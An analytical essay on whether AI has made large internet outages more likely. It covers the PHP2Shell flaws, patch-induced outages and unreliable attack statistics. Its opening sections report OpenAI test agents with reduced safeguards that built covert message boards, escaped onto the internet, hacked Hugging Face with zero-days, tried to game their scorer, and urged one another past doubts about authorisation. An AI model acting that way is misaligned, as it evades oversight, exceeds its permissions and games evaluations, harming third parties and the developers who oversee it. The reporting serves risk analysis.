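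The incident he cites began while OpenAI was testing an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, with reduced safeguards. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access, but they could use an internal server to install software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents in earlier training runs started leaving each other notes on that server on 12 May. Two weeks later, an agent got onto the internet through it.

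On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded the server and caused an outage inside OpenAI. Staff removed exposed passwords and rebuilt the server, which unintentionally erased the notes. They did not understand how the agents had been using the server, so they restarted the tests, and by 8 July the agents had set up a new message board.

Two days later an agent found working passwords that people had left exposed on the internet. The passwords were for Hugging Face, an online library of AI models and data. Over the weekend of 11 and 12 July the agents used zero-days to run their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. They then gained administrator control of several groups of machines and collected passwords for databases and cloud services.

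METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, investigated the events of 7 to 13 July at OpenAI's request. They counted about 1,200 agents on the message board and 700 that joined the attack (reported in Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The agents already had the answers to their exercises and were mostly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could appear to have solved the exercises properly. OpenAI says its scorer did not check how the agents got their answers, so the attack gained them nothing.

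Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company's AI-assisted monitoring detected the intrusion. Staff closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen passwords. They found no sign that anyone had altered the public models and data, which many other organisations download. OpenAI did not realise that its own agents were responsible until 20 July, a week after the attack peaked.

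The attack caused very little disruption to services, but the agents got deep into a supplier that much of the AI industry uses. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, gave her personal opinion that it was "a major warning shot".

### Could a swarm hold on to the internet?

Besides faulting Amodei for giving no mechanism, Martin said that the scenario assumed no monitoring, Johnson reports.

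In the Hugging Face incident, the agents found their own zero-days and kept going after OpenAI rebuilt the server they depended on. OpenAI's monitoring missed the attack for days, even though the agents were running on OpenAI's own computers. But Hugging Face did notice, and the agents came back in July partly because OpenAI restarted the tests and kept supplying them with computing power. A botnet large enough to take over the internet would also be much easier to notice than a break-in at one company, and thousands of organisations would be trying to remove it.

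AI seems to help criminals keep a botnet running. Operators send orders to the hijacked devices from a control server, which police often try to seize. Trend Micro's *Six Minutes to Compromise* describes a lone Russian-speaking criminal who moved a working botnet to a new control system in six minutes, with AI doing almost 90% of the work. Moving that quickly would make a seizure less useful, as long as the devices could find the new server. Police can also arrest the operator, but that would not stop AI agents acting on their own.

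Matt Tait, who used to work for the British intelligence agency GCHQ, saw "zero chance" that Anthropic's most capable models could extract themselves and run elsewhere. He said advanced models need extremely expensive machines that are "functionally supercomputers" and exist almost only in data centres. He was responding to Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic employee, who had told CBS News that people could not "unplug" an advanced model because it would copy itself to thousands of computers.

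An AI swarm could control home computers and cameras without running on them, just as a person operates an ordinary botnet remotely. Tait is probably right that these devices cannot run the strongest models. OpenAI's agents did their reasoning on OpenAI's machines and acted through servers at other companies. The scenario Amodei warns about requires only a model that keeps running somewhere and can send orders out.

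Rob T. Lee's objection that somebody must supply the computing power, and could cut it off, still applies, but attackers can rent machines under false names or steal access to them. The agents in July took cloud passwords from Hugging Face. Attackers can also choose a smaller open model. Hugging Face ran one, GLM-5.2, on its own machines to analyse more than 17,000 of the intruders' recorded actions after commercial models refused to process the attack data. A thief with access to a similar company's machines could run the same model. Sabin reports that Anthropic has seen attackers switch to open models after Claude's safeguards hindered them.

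Rented and stolen computing still has a cost, which rises as the targets become more varied. Based on GPT-6.2 Astra's median figures, taking over a million different company networks would cost $168 million and would take 10,000 agents working at once about two months. The real cost could be lower for weakly protected networks and much higher for those with active defenders. Taking over a million identical cameras would be far cheaper, since one exploit might work on all of them. That is a good reason to expect a swarm to capture many similar devices, or a few suppliers, long before it could capture the whole internet.

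The July swarm gives some support to Guerrero-Saade's point that hacking something is not the same as controlling it. Agents got in one another's way, and one posted on the message board that others were blocking its work and had ignored its requests to pause. Running the internet's many networks would take much better coordination than the swarm showed.

Causing an outage takes less, because breaking a service is easier than running it. Jack Nelson of the software company Ivanti told Sabin that a swarm "does not need to be perfect to be dangerous". The July agents had administrator-level access but did not use it to shut anything down, so we can't tell from the incident how long Hugging Face would have been offline if they had.

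There is therefore little evidence for Amodei's full claim. A swarm could much more plausibly put one important supplier out of action for several days. Agents have broken into a supplier and resumed their activity after a partial clean-up, and NotPetya and CrowdStrike showed how much harm a problem at one supplier can cause.

### Who would want an outage?

Criminals who use ransomware mostly do not want to cause large outages, because they need victims who can pay and want to avoid police attention. In May 2021 a gang called DarkSide attacked the office computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries almost half of the fuel used on the US East Coast. The company shut the pipeline for five days as a precaution, and drivers emptied petrol stations. DarkSide said it wanted money and had not meant to cause problems for society. The US government recovered about half of the ransom, and the gang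 soon announced that it was closing.

The case also shows why a profit motive only partly protects against outages. The gang did not want to stop the fuel supply, but it did not know or care enough about its victim to avoid doing so. If AI lets criminals attack many more companies at once, with less attention to each, they will probably cause more outages like this one by mistake.

States can cause greater damage but have more to lose. Russia hacked the power grid in Ukraine, which had little ability to respond in kind, but has not caused a similar blackout in a NATO country. A state may still break into power or telephone networks in peacetime so that it can disrupt them in a war. About an hour before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, its hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on the Viasat satellite network. The attack also cut remote monitoring of thousands of wind turbines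 in Germany. Russia had already decided to invade, so fear of retaliation mattered less.

People who want disruption for its own sake are harder to deter, but they would need more than intent to cause a large outage. The agents in the July Hugging Face incident had a powerful unreleased model, few safeguards and OpenAI's computing budget, which a malicious outsider would have to obtain somehow. The agents also never had to keep a service down while its owner tried to restore it. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* therefore goes too far when it concludes from the incident that the capabilities now exist and that malicious intent is "the only missing ingredient".

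An AI agent might cause an outage without any hostile intent. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who led the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command, has warned of an accidental outage caused by an out-of-control agent. He joined OpenAI's board in 2024, so he is not a neutral observer, but the July records contain a small example of agents that rules did not reliably stop. Some noted that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorised and carried on. When one hesitated, another told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline.

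The agents caused the 4 July outage by sending too much traffic to a server they needed. It affected only OpenAI's internal work. If thousands of companies had depended on that server, the agents could have caused a large-scale outage while only trying to pass a test.

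## Can the rush to fix flaws cause outages?

Defenders can also cause an outage by accident, because every patch changes a working system. Testing the patch first can reduce this risk, but attackers can still exploit the flaw during testing.

A patch can fix a flaw and still break something else. Suppose a database maker stops its program from accepting a dangerous type of request, and an airline's old booking system sends requests of that type. Once the airline installs the patch, it can't sell tickets. Careful companies look for such problems by trying the patch on a copy of their systems, or by installing it on a few machines before the rest.

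How long they should wait depends on how soon attackers are likely to break in. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new patch has a 2% chance of causing an outage that costs $100,000, and that each day of testing halves that chance. A break-in through the unpatched flaw would cost $4 million. The table gives the expected cost per patch if the daily chance of a break-in is 1 in 100,000 (slow attackers) or 1 in 10,000 (fast attackers).

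| Days of testing | Chance that the patch causes an outage | Expected cost, slow attackers | Expected cost, fast attackers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2% | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| 1 | 1% | $1,040 | $1,400 |
| 2 | 0.5% | $580 | $1,300 |
| 5 | 0.06% | $263 | $2,063 |
| 10 | 0.002% | $402 | $4,002 |

If attackers are slow, the company's best choice is to test each patch for five days, and about one patch in 1,600 then causes an outage. If attackers are fast, its best choice is to test for only two days, and one patch in 200 causes an outage. Each patch is therefore eight times as likely to cause an outage when attackers are fast, even though the company chooses the best testing time in both cases.

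AI also increases the number of patches. If one change in a thousand causes an outage, a company that makes 500 security changes a year will have one such outage every two years. With 5,000 changes, it will have five a year. Shorter testing would raise the number further.

Nobody has yet measured a tenfold rise in patches across the industry. The number of critical flaws published each day has roughly doubled since April, which would mean one outage a year on the same assumptions. Companies can also install many patches at once, which means fewer risky moments but makes it harder to work out which patch broke something.

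Attackers left companies very little time to test WordPress patches in July 2026. WordPress, the most widely used program for building websites, released emergency patches on 17 July for two flaws that together let a stranger take full control of a site. According to CybelAngel's *4 Things we Learned About WP2Shell This Week* (2026), attackers were exploiting the flaws three days later. A company that tested the patches for five days before installing them would have been exposed to these attacks for two days.

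Hurried repairs caused at least one known failure before the 2026 models appeared. In December 2025, Cloudflare was changing its filters to protect customers from a newly published flaw in React, a popular tool for building web pages, when part of its network began returning errors. Cloudflare said the errors lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers who accounted for 28% of its web traffic. The failure was too short to count as a large-scale outage, but a faulty CrowdStrike update in 2024 had kept computers down for much longer.

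### Two flaws in PHP

About 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. In October 2026 its maintainers had to deal with two flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that let a stranger run programs on a web server without a password.

PHP limits how much memory each web request can use. If a request reached the limit at exactly the wrong moment, PHP could leave some internal data half-prepared and later treat it as complete. A developer first noticed this problem in 2024 while fixing something else, according to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). The security team suspected that attackers could exploit it but found no way to do so.

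Every repair the team considered risked breaking existing websites, giving attackers a new way to crash servers, or forcing the makers of many add-ons to change their code. The team made decisions by consensus and feared choosing wrongly, so work stopped and restarted for months. The flaw stayed open largely because the team was worried about breaking things, and the Foundation later called the delay "a structural failure".

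AI-assisted research ended the argument on 11 August 2026, when a researcher at Calif, the firm that later worked on the WeChat worm, reported a working attack based on the same problem. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) says Calif had used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol during an audit that OpenAI paid for. OpenAI independently reported the same cause that day, and the security firm Wiz, which also used Google's Gemini 4 Argon, followed on 24 August. In the second flaw, a fatal error could leave PHP referring to memory from an earlier visitor's request, which a later request could misuse.

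AI deserves only part of the credit. A person spotted the first signs in 2024, and Calif said that knowing PHP's history mattered more than the model. Wiz's researchers said that proving the danger took "an exceptionally complex chain of steps" (Sabin, 2026, *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code*). The models probably helped most in turning a suspected weakness into a working attack, after which the team could no longer delay the fix.

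AI also made the team's work harder. Between 1 July and the October release, the team published 15 flaws and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. A person still had to make every decision and work on every patch.

### The leak

The Foundation planned to release the fix on 22 October. Everyone involved tried to keep the flaws secret until then because AI models can write exploits quickly (Krazit, 2026, *How the security community found the PHP flaws but stumbled*).

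At about 15:00 UTC on 20 October, the flaws' official reference numbers began circulating online. A forum user later admitted accidentally breaking the embargo, saying they hadn't known about any restrictions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*. The PHP team brought the release forward to 14:00 UTC on 21 October and reserved the right to release it even earlier, according to Redmond (2026), *Critical PHP Security Release Coming Tomorrow (October 21)*. Node.js, another common tool for running websites, had a security release due the same day, so some administrators had two urgent updates to install.

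Calif then mistakenly published a video of its attack working, and copies kept circulating after it deleted the original, according to Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*. People began sharing attempts at an exploit that evening, though the Foundation found none that worked. Early on 21 October, the software company Chainguard, which had received the patch in advance, published files containing it. Attackers could now study the fix while most PHP users were still waiting for it. Chainguard did not answer Greig's request for comment.

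The PHP team released the updates at 13:40 UTC, 20 minutes ahead of the new schedule. EconoTimes' *PHP’s Emergency Fixes Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff* (2026) reports that a volunteer, Ondřej Surý, prepared the installable packages.

### Closing the site to be safe

Hundreds of websites closed on 21 October rather than wait for the patch, after Britain's NCSC and CERT-EU, which protects the computers of EU institutions, advised organisations to take systems offline. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, took some supporting services offline until it could patch them safely and warned that its wikis might also go down, according to EconoTimes' *PHP Patches Two Critical Flaws Found Through AI-Assisted Research* (2026). Popular AI pointed out in *PHP2Shell* (2026) that these closures were precautions and did not show that anyone had hacked the sites.

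Some owners could switch off part of a site instead. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a developer who suggested blocking every request that might contain an uploaded file. This lowered the risk for a few hours, but visitors could no longer send photographs or documents.

In December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the response had been an overreaction. The answer depends on what a site's owner stood to lose. Suppose closing a site for six hours costs $30,000 and a break-in would cost $3 million. Closing is then worthwhile if the chance of a break-in during those hours is above 1%. On 21 October, owners had no good way of knowing whether the chance was that high. Later evidence suggests it was below 1% for most sites.

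Amazon's decoy servers recorded an attempt to use the flaws on 17 October, three days before the leak, so better secrecy would not have kept the flaws from every attacker. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that mass activity began soon after the patches came out.

Very few of the attempts are known to have worked. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that by 26 October a laboratory in Delft had counted more than 50,000 attempts from over 600 addresses in 70 countries. Adel Karimi of the AI company Perplexity recorded 35 successful attacks, but they were on decoy servers he had set up to be easy to attack. The security firm Unit 42 withdrew its statement that attackers had used the flaws against a European government agency. There was still no public report of a successful attack on a real organisation.

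That changed two days later, when Corvin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* that hackers linked to China had used the flaws against targets in four countries, compromising 24 firewalls and breaching a network connected to the US government. The intrusion was serious but far smaller than the mass attack people had feared. Precautions seem to have interrupted more websites in October than attackers did.

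The closures and patches may have prevented other attacks, so the small number that succeeded doesn't prove the alarm was unnecessary. OpenAI and its partners, including Cloudflare, had also prepared protections before the flaws became public (OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*). The danger was not over. Trail of Bits, another security firm, says it has an unpublished exploit that works on ordinary servers. Greig cites a count of 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, of which at least 758,000 used versions too old to receive the patch.

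PHP users soon had to update again. On 23 October someone published another serious flaw, which the team fixed about four weeks later (Arghire (2026), in *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*). On 19 November the team released patches for seven critical flaws, one of which existed because an October fix was incomplete (Arghire (2026), in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*). The leak probably didn't cause the incomplete fix, since the team had worked on the October fixes for ten weeks and lost only the last day. But every website owner who had rushed to install the first update now had to install a second, which could also break something.

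### The outages of November

About three weeks after the PHP emergency, several well-known services in the United States failed within days of one another. Skinner, writing on 22 November, gives the order of the main failures but only rough dates. The table adds the airlines listed by the Council on Foreign Relations, and its last column gives the causes reported in the two accounts.

| Date | Service | What happened | Cause given by the operator or officials |
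| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| About 9 to 13 November | Microsoft 365 | Down for a day, affecting millions of users | None |
| A Friday, probably 13 November | US air traffic | Nationwide ground stop lasting hours | Ageing equipment failed during an upgrade |
| Mid-November | Banks | Problems with transactions | None |
| Mid-November | Apple | Disruption | None |
| Mid-November | National Security Agency | Internal systems disrupted | None |
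| November | United and Delta Airlines | Disruption | None |

Only the Federal Aviation Administration's ground stop has a stated cause, which President Trump described as "very, very old equipment that had a heart attack". The troubles at United and Delta may not have been separate failures, because a nationwide ground stop would have delayed their flights too.

US officials said they had found no evidence that the outages were connected or malicious. Politicians from both parties still asked for more information, and Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, said it was unclear whether "some malignant activity" was involved. On 25 November the security author Eric O'Neill described the events as cyberattacks in an appearance on CNN, according to Raw Story's *Expert sounds the alarm as cyber threat grows at 'extraordinary rate'* (2026). Hackers had broken into several government agencies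 around the same time, which made the two kinds of event easy to confuse. Officials could still find evidence that the outages were attacks, but nobody has produced any.

James Lindsay of the Council on Foreign Relations offers a different explanation, writing that the cause "appears" to have been work to patch flaws that AI had found. Later in the article, he drops that caution when summarising the views of his colleague Adam Segal, and says many of the outages happened this way. Emerson Brooking told Skinner that every attempt to fix a flaw risks knocking other systems offline, and that Americans had just seen this happen repeatedly. Neither Lindsay nor Brooking links any outage to a particular patch.

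To confirm this explanation for an outage, investigators would have to show that a change to the system caused it, that the change was a security fix, and that AI had found the flaw. The officials' account of the ground stop supports only the first point, because it describes replacing worn-out equipment rather than patching a flaw. Neither account establishes that a system change caused the failures at Microsoft, Apple, the banks or the National Security Agency. The first failures came several days before PHP released its seven November patches, so the patches can't explain them.

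Coincidence is also possible. Amazon, Microsoft and Cloudflare all had large outages in October and November 2025, without any attack. After a big failure makes the news, journalists also report smaller ones they would otherwise have ignored. Lindsay's explanation is plausible and may be right for some of the November outages, but for now it is an inference.

### Outages without an attacker

The PHP case shows that AI-driven discovery can interrupt services without a successful attack. AI helped researchers prove that a flaw was dangerous, and hundreds of site owners then closed their own sites. If faulty patches add to such closures, outages could become more common even if every attack failed.

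An administrator installing an urgent patch can cause an outage by accident. This risk is missing from the argument that networks have always been insecure. According to that argument, networks haven't collapsed because attackers were held back by limits such as a shortage of skill, a wish to avoid prison or fear of retaliation. None of these restrains an administrator with an urgent patch to install. People who take the threat more seriously will also make more changes, and make them sooner.

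Lindsay replies that a flight delayed by a few hours, or a bank account that is briefly unavailable, is "a small price to pay" for preventing much worse attacks. At a hypothetical company, rushed patches cause five three-hour outages a year, or 15 hours in total. Without the patches, an attack would stop the company's work for ten days once every eight years, an average of 30 hours a year. If the patches prevent every attack, they reduce downtime by 15 hours a year overall. If they prevent only a third of attacks, they prevent 10 hours of downtime a year but cause 15.

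Long outages usually do more harm per hour than short ones, which strengthens Lindsay's case. But his reply is still a reasonable guess, because nobody has measured how many attacks the patches of 2026 prevented. Defenders can also make patching safer. Filters like the ones Cloudflare prepared for PHP can block known attacks while a company tests the patch, although Cloudflare's failure in December 2025 shows that filters can break things too. AI could also cut the time for some tests from days to hours.

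The risks also differ between organisations. Large companies can patch quickly and recover quickly when a patch goes wrong. Lindsay warns that many smaller organisations and government agencies may not fix their flaws until it is too late. Those that delay will have fewer outages from patches but will remain exposed to the attacks the patches were meant to stop.

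## Have attacks and losses risen since the 2026 models appeared?

Some measures of hacking rose in 2026 and others fell, but very few count outages. The Atlantic Council's *Counting the costs* describes a "critical blind spot" in US policy, because officials lack reliable figures on how much harm cyber incidents cause and whether security is improving. Most published statistics track things that are easier to count, which can rise even if outages don't.

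| What people count | How the number can rise without more outages |
| --- | --- |
| Flaws | Defenders search more code and publish what they fix |
| Attempts | Programs try more addresses, and ordinary defences stop them |
| Intrusions | Intruders read or copy files and leave the systems running |
| Thefts | One thief finds a richer victim |

Only a count of outages bears directly on whether AI has made them more likely.

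### Flaws

The number of published flaws has risen most steeply, and it kept rising after the jump that Epoch AI found in the spring. *A cyber-storm watch went out last month, and almost nobody reported it* (Ward, 2026) shows that the number of flaws published each week in the US government's database peaked at 5,461 in the week of 12 October. That is roughly ten times the weekly average since 2018, based on Zero Day Clock's total of 235,000. That week may be unrepresentative, though, because a database sometimes publishes a backlog all at once.

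A flaw appears in the database because somebody found and reported it, often after the maker had prepared a patch. Attackers are known to use only about 1.5% of published flaws, or about eight of the roughly 550 published each week. With AI's help, defenders might publish 5,461 a week. Attackers would still use about eight if they never touched the additional flaws, but about 82 if they went on using 1.5%. The number of published flaws is therefore not enough to tell whether the danger has grown.

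The PHP flaws of October were serious but caused little visible harm. Hunt (2026), in *Weekly Update 527*, doubts that quick patching explains this, because a great many neglected websites never got the patch and there was no wave of break-ins at those sites either. This suggests the flaws were hard to exploit in practice, although some break-ins stay hidden for months.

### Attempts and intrusions

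Epoch AI and the polling firm Ipsos surveyed US adults in June 2026, the month Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, and again in September. Edelman's *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents* reports no detectable increase between the two polls in the share who had experienced a cyber incident. The polls are useful evidence because they don't depend on security firms, which benefit from alarm, or on victims' willingness to tell the authorities.

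However, a real increase could be too small for the polls to detect. Suppose two polls each question 1,000 people, and 10% report an incident in the first. Chance alone could easily move the second result by a point or two, so only a rise of about 2.6 points would stand out clearly. The share of victims could therefore grow by a fifth, from 10% to 12%, undetected. With 5,000 people in each poll, a rise of about 1.2 points would stand out.

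The polls also measure attacks on individuals better than attacks on organizations. People usually notice a hijacked email account or a fraudulent card payment, but they are less likely to know that someone has broken into their employer's or water company's network. The result is good evidence against a sudden wave of attacks on ordinary people over that summer, but we can infer little from it about the risk of a large outage.

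Ransomware and destructive attacks are more relevant to the risk of outages because they stop computers from working. The Council on Foreign Relations cites *Judge the cyber apocalypse by the data, not the headlines*, an article by Georgetown University's CSET, which reports that by some measures such attacks have become less common in recent months, even as AI exposed more flaws. If AI had already given criminals a large advantage, one would expect to see it in these figures.

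Industrial companies may be an exception. *Industrial Ransomware Analysis for Q3 2026* (Mooney, 2026), from the security firm Dragos, reports that ransomware attacks on them rose 11% in the third quarter, and points to flaws in the devices that connect their networks to the internet. A rise in these attacks can matter even if the total falls, because a stopped factory or pipeline affects more people than a stopped office. But an 11% rise in one quarter could be ordinary variation.

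Ransomware counts have two further problems, which bias them in opposite directions. The first is that many victims disclose an attack only after weeks or months. If there are 100 attacks every month and half of the victims take more than a month to disclose them, the latest month's count will be only 50, and attacks will appear to be falling when they are steady. Some of the recent decline could disappear as late reports arrive.

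The other problem is that many researchers count attacks by collecting the names of victims that gangs publish on their websites. Gangs mostly name the victims who refuse to pay, and more victims are refusing. In Semperis' *Ransomware Risk Report* (2026), 59% of surveyed organisations had paid, down from 69% a year earlier and 78% in 2024. If gangs attacked 1,000 organisations in each of the last two years and named everyone who refused, the list would grow from 310 names to 410. That is a 32% rise with no additional attacks, so an 11% rise in such a list would be weak evidence that attacks had increased. A fall would be stronger evidence that attacks had decreased, because the additional refusals should have made the list longer.

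Trends drawn from news coverage are even less reliable. Coleman (2026), in *The Hacking Curve Just Went Vertical*, draws a steeply rising line based partly on more than a decade of press reports, and calls it "an illustrative curve, not a census". Journalists write about hacking far more than they did in 2010, so such a line would probably have risen even if attacks had not.

Coleman also quotes Verizon's 2026 report, in which exploited flaws became the most common way into an organisation for the first time in 19 years. Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) found the opposite trend among ransomware victims, with exploited flaws losing their place as the leading cause after three years. Both can be right, since Verizon studies breaches of every kind, but the difference shows how much a trend depends on whom the researchers ask. Neither report provides much evidence about the 2026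 models, because Verizon's came out in May and Sophos questioned its 2,158 respondents from January to March about the previous twelve months.

### What does "linked to AI" mean?

In October 2026, CBS News published *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds*. The figure comes from a survey of 1,200 IT and security professionals in nine countries by Semperis, a company that sells protection for the systems that check employees' logins.

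Everyone in the survey worked for an organisation that had suffered at least one successful ransomware attack (Pogorelec, 2026, *Ransomware pressure now reaches employees' homes and families*), so the results can't show whether the number of victims has grown. If criminals carried out 1,000 attacks last year and 1,000 this year, but started using AI in most of them, the AI share would rise sharply while the total stayed the same. The same caution applies to the "marked rise" in AI-driven attacks that Britain's NCSC reported in November.

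"Linked" is also a broad term. Semperis says attackers used AI "in some way" in 84% of attacks, which could include asking a chatbot to correct the grammar of an email. Only 40% of respondents said they had suffered an "AI-based" ransomware attack. Another 44% said attackers had exploited their organisation's own AI systems, which is a new weakness but doesn't require the attacker to use AI.

The two accounts of the survey also describe the 84% differently, Semperis as a share of attacks and CBS News as a share of victims. The difference matters because 69% of the organisations had suffered several attacks within a year. If ten organisations each suffered three attacks, and eight of the organisations saw AI in only one of their three, AI would have affected 80% of the victims but 27% of the attacks.

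Victims may not know whether the attackers used AI, because they see the deceptive email but not the program that wrote it. They may assume that any fluent message came from AI. The same doubt applies to another study of ransomware victims, described in *Two-Thirds of Ransomware Victims Say AI Boosted Attack Effectiveness* (Palmer, 2026), in which two-thirds said that AI had made the attacks more effective.

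AI agents that carry out much of the break-in themselves still seem to be rare. In November 2026 the security firm Bitdefender described a ransomware attack on European schools in which a person did some of the work and an AI agent did the rest. It was the first such case the firm had investigated, according to Baciu in *3AM Hits European Schools*. Investigators could have missed earlier cases, since an agent and a person may leave similar traces. Even so, a first case in November is far from 84%, and this rare use of AI is the one that would let a gang attack more companies than its skilled members have time for.

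Only 42% of the victims in the Semperis survey reported that the attack had disrupted their business. If that is typical, more than half of successful ransomware attacks cause no significant outage, and nearly all of the others disrupt only one organisation.

### Thefts and ransoms

The largest single loss of 2026 is North Korean hackers' theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October. A headline alongside *2026 Q3 Ransomware Report* (Harpur, 2026), published by the security firm BlackFog, puts the loss at $6.3 billion and calls it potentially the largest cryptocurrency theft in history. That is about four times the $1.5 billion that North Korean hackers took from another exchange, Bybit, in February 2025.

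The theft shows that skilled state hackers can still get into a rich company, as they could before 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations cites it, along with recent break-ins at the CIA, the FBI, the Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security and the US Air Force, as a sign that some organisations have fallen behind the hackers, but gives no evidence that AI made the theft possible. The government intrusions are serious, but breaking into an agency doesn't stop it from working.

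Theft also differs from an outage because the thief gains most of what the victim loses, whereas much of the work lost in an outage benefits nobody. A total that combines the two is hard to interpret. Binance alone lost more than the $5.4 billion that Parametrix estimates the CrowdStrike failure cost the Fortune 500, but a theft from one exchange doesn't ground flights or close clinics.

Ransoms are an equally poor guide to disruption. According to CSIS's *Who Pays?*, Colonial Pipeline paid $4.4 million in 2021 and the law firm Weil, Gotshal & Manges paid $19 million in 2026. Colonial paid far less, but the attack on it interrupted almost half of the fuel supply to the US East Coast. CSIS also thinks that published figures for other costs, such as lost business and repairs, are probably too low.

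### What eight quiet months can prove

By early December 2026, eight months after Anthropic announced Mythos, no attack was known to have caused an outage on the scale of NotPetya. How strongly this counts against the warnings depends on how often such outages happened before.

Suppose that attacks causing outages worth more than $10 billion used to happen once in ten years on average. NotPetya, in 2017, is the best-known recent example, so this is a reasonable guess. If such events happen at random at an average rate of *λ* per year, the Poisson formula gives the chance of having none in *t* years:

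e^(−*λt*)

Here e is a constant, about 2.718. With a rate of 0.1 per year and a period of eight months, or 0.667 years, the chance is:

e^(−0.1 × 0.667) = 94%

If AI had made these outages five times as frequent, the rate would be 0.5 per year:

e^(−0.5 × 0.667) = 72%

A quiet eight months was therefore the likely result whether or not the danger had grown fivefold.

The quiet months are slight evidence against a fivefold rise in the rate. They had a 72% chance of happening if the rate had risen that much and a 94% chance if it hadn't, so the odds of a rise should be multiplied by 0.77 (72% divided by 94%). Someone who thought in April that a fivefold rise was as likely as not should now put its probability at 43%. Someone who began at 20% should now be at about 16%, and someone who began at 80% should be at about 75%.

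Even these small changes are probably too large. Few attackers could get the strongest models without safeguards during most of 2026. If the higher rate had applied for only the last two of the eight months, the person who began at 50% should drop only to 48%. The formula also assumes that one outage doesn't make another more likely. But the costly worms of 1999 to 2004 came in clusters, partly because attackers copied one another. When events cluster, long quiet periods are common even if the average rate is high.

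A quiet period would have to last much longer to be strong evidence against a rise in risk. On the same assumptions, almost two years without an outage above $10 billion would halve the odds of a fivefold rise, and nearly six years would cut them to a tenth of their starting value.

A single such outage would change opinions far more. The chance of at least one in eight months is about 6% at the old rate and 28% at the higher one, a ratio of 4.4. Someone who initially gave the higher rate a 50% chance of being correct should then move to about 81%. The outage would still not be proof, because NotPetya happened without AI.

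Smaller events happen more often, so their absence is stronger evidence. Johansmeyer's list has ten events from 2005 to 2025 that cost at least $800 million each, or about one every two years. The next table compares them with the largest outages and with a type of attack that has happened about once a year. Its last column shows what probability someone who started at 50% should hold if no such event occurred in eight months.

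| Event | Chance of none at the old rate | Chance of none at five times the rate | New probability of a fivefold rise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Once in ten years (over $10 billion) | 94% | 72% | 43% |
| Once in two years (over $800 million) | 72% | 19% | 21% |
| Once a year | 51% | 4% | 7% |

Eight months without the kind of event that usually happens about once a year would be strong evidence that such events had not become five times as frequent. It would be weaker evidence about the largest outages, which might have different causes.

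### Signs that would appear sooner

An article in Lawfare suggests deciding in advance what defenders would expect to see if the advantage were shifting to them, then checking several independent datasets. If the datasets agree, each one's faults matter less. As of late 2026 they don't yet agree, but some deserve more attention than others.

Aviation authorities study near misses between planes because crashes are too rare to learn from quickly. The equivalent for outages is an intruder gaining enough control of a supplier to shut down its customers, but not doing so. OpenAI's agents had administrator access at Hugging Face in July, so that incident counts as a near miss. But companies rarely have to report near misses, and a new law requiring them to do so would sharply increase the reported number even if the danger hadn't changed.

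Sophos's annual survey of recovery times and costs is also worth watching, and the 2026 edition provides a baseline from just before Mythos appeared. The survey found that the typical ransom had fallen but the average recovery cost had risen. Organisations with 100 to 250 employees had fallen further behind larger ones at stopping attacks before criminals encrypted their files. A repeat of the survey in early 2027 would cover most of the new models' first year.

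Recovery figures can understate disruption because some companies restart too early. Pogorelec describes businesses that restore their services before they know whether the intruders are gone, which can lead to a second attack. If a firm resumes work after two days and then loses another five, a survey might record two days of disruption instead of seven. Many firms are also poorly prepared to recover. Only half of the victims in the Semperis survey had dedicated backups of their login systems, which must work before employees can use most other systems.

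Insurance prices are a useful measure of risk because insurers lose money if they underestimate it. Insurance claims also exclude most of the noise in other statistics, since failed attacks rarely lead to a payment. In the Semperis survey, 42% of the victims said that their insurer had cancelled their cover or raised the price. That isn't evidence of a general rise in prices, because insurers tend to charge customers more after an attack anyway. Prices for companies that have made no claim would be better evidence.

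Insurance prices can still change for reasons other than risk, such as competition between insurers. Government support could also hide a change in risk, because insurers have less reason to charge for the worst losses if they expect the government to cover them. The Irregular Warfare Initiative reports that the US Treasury was exploring a way to provide insurers with capital after a major cyber catastrophe.

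Attacks that reach many firms through one supplier are probably the best early sign, because they raise the number of organisations that could fail together. In Coleman's figures from Verizon, the share of breaches involving a supplier or other outside company rose by 60%, to 48%, which implies 30% the year before. Most of those breaches were thefts, and they came before the 2026 models.

The criminal gang CL0P has specialised in such attacks. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) describes five campaigns between early 2021 and late 2025. In each, the gang got a zero-day in a product that many companies used, copied data from as many of them as it could before anyone noticed, and demanded money from each. The latest campaign used a flaw in Oracle's business software. The gang didn't scramble its victims' files, so the companies could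 keep working.

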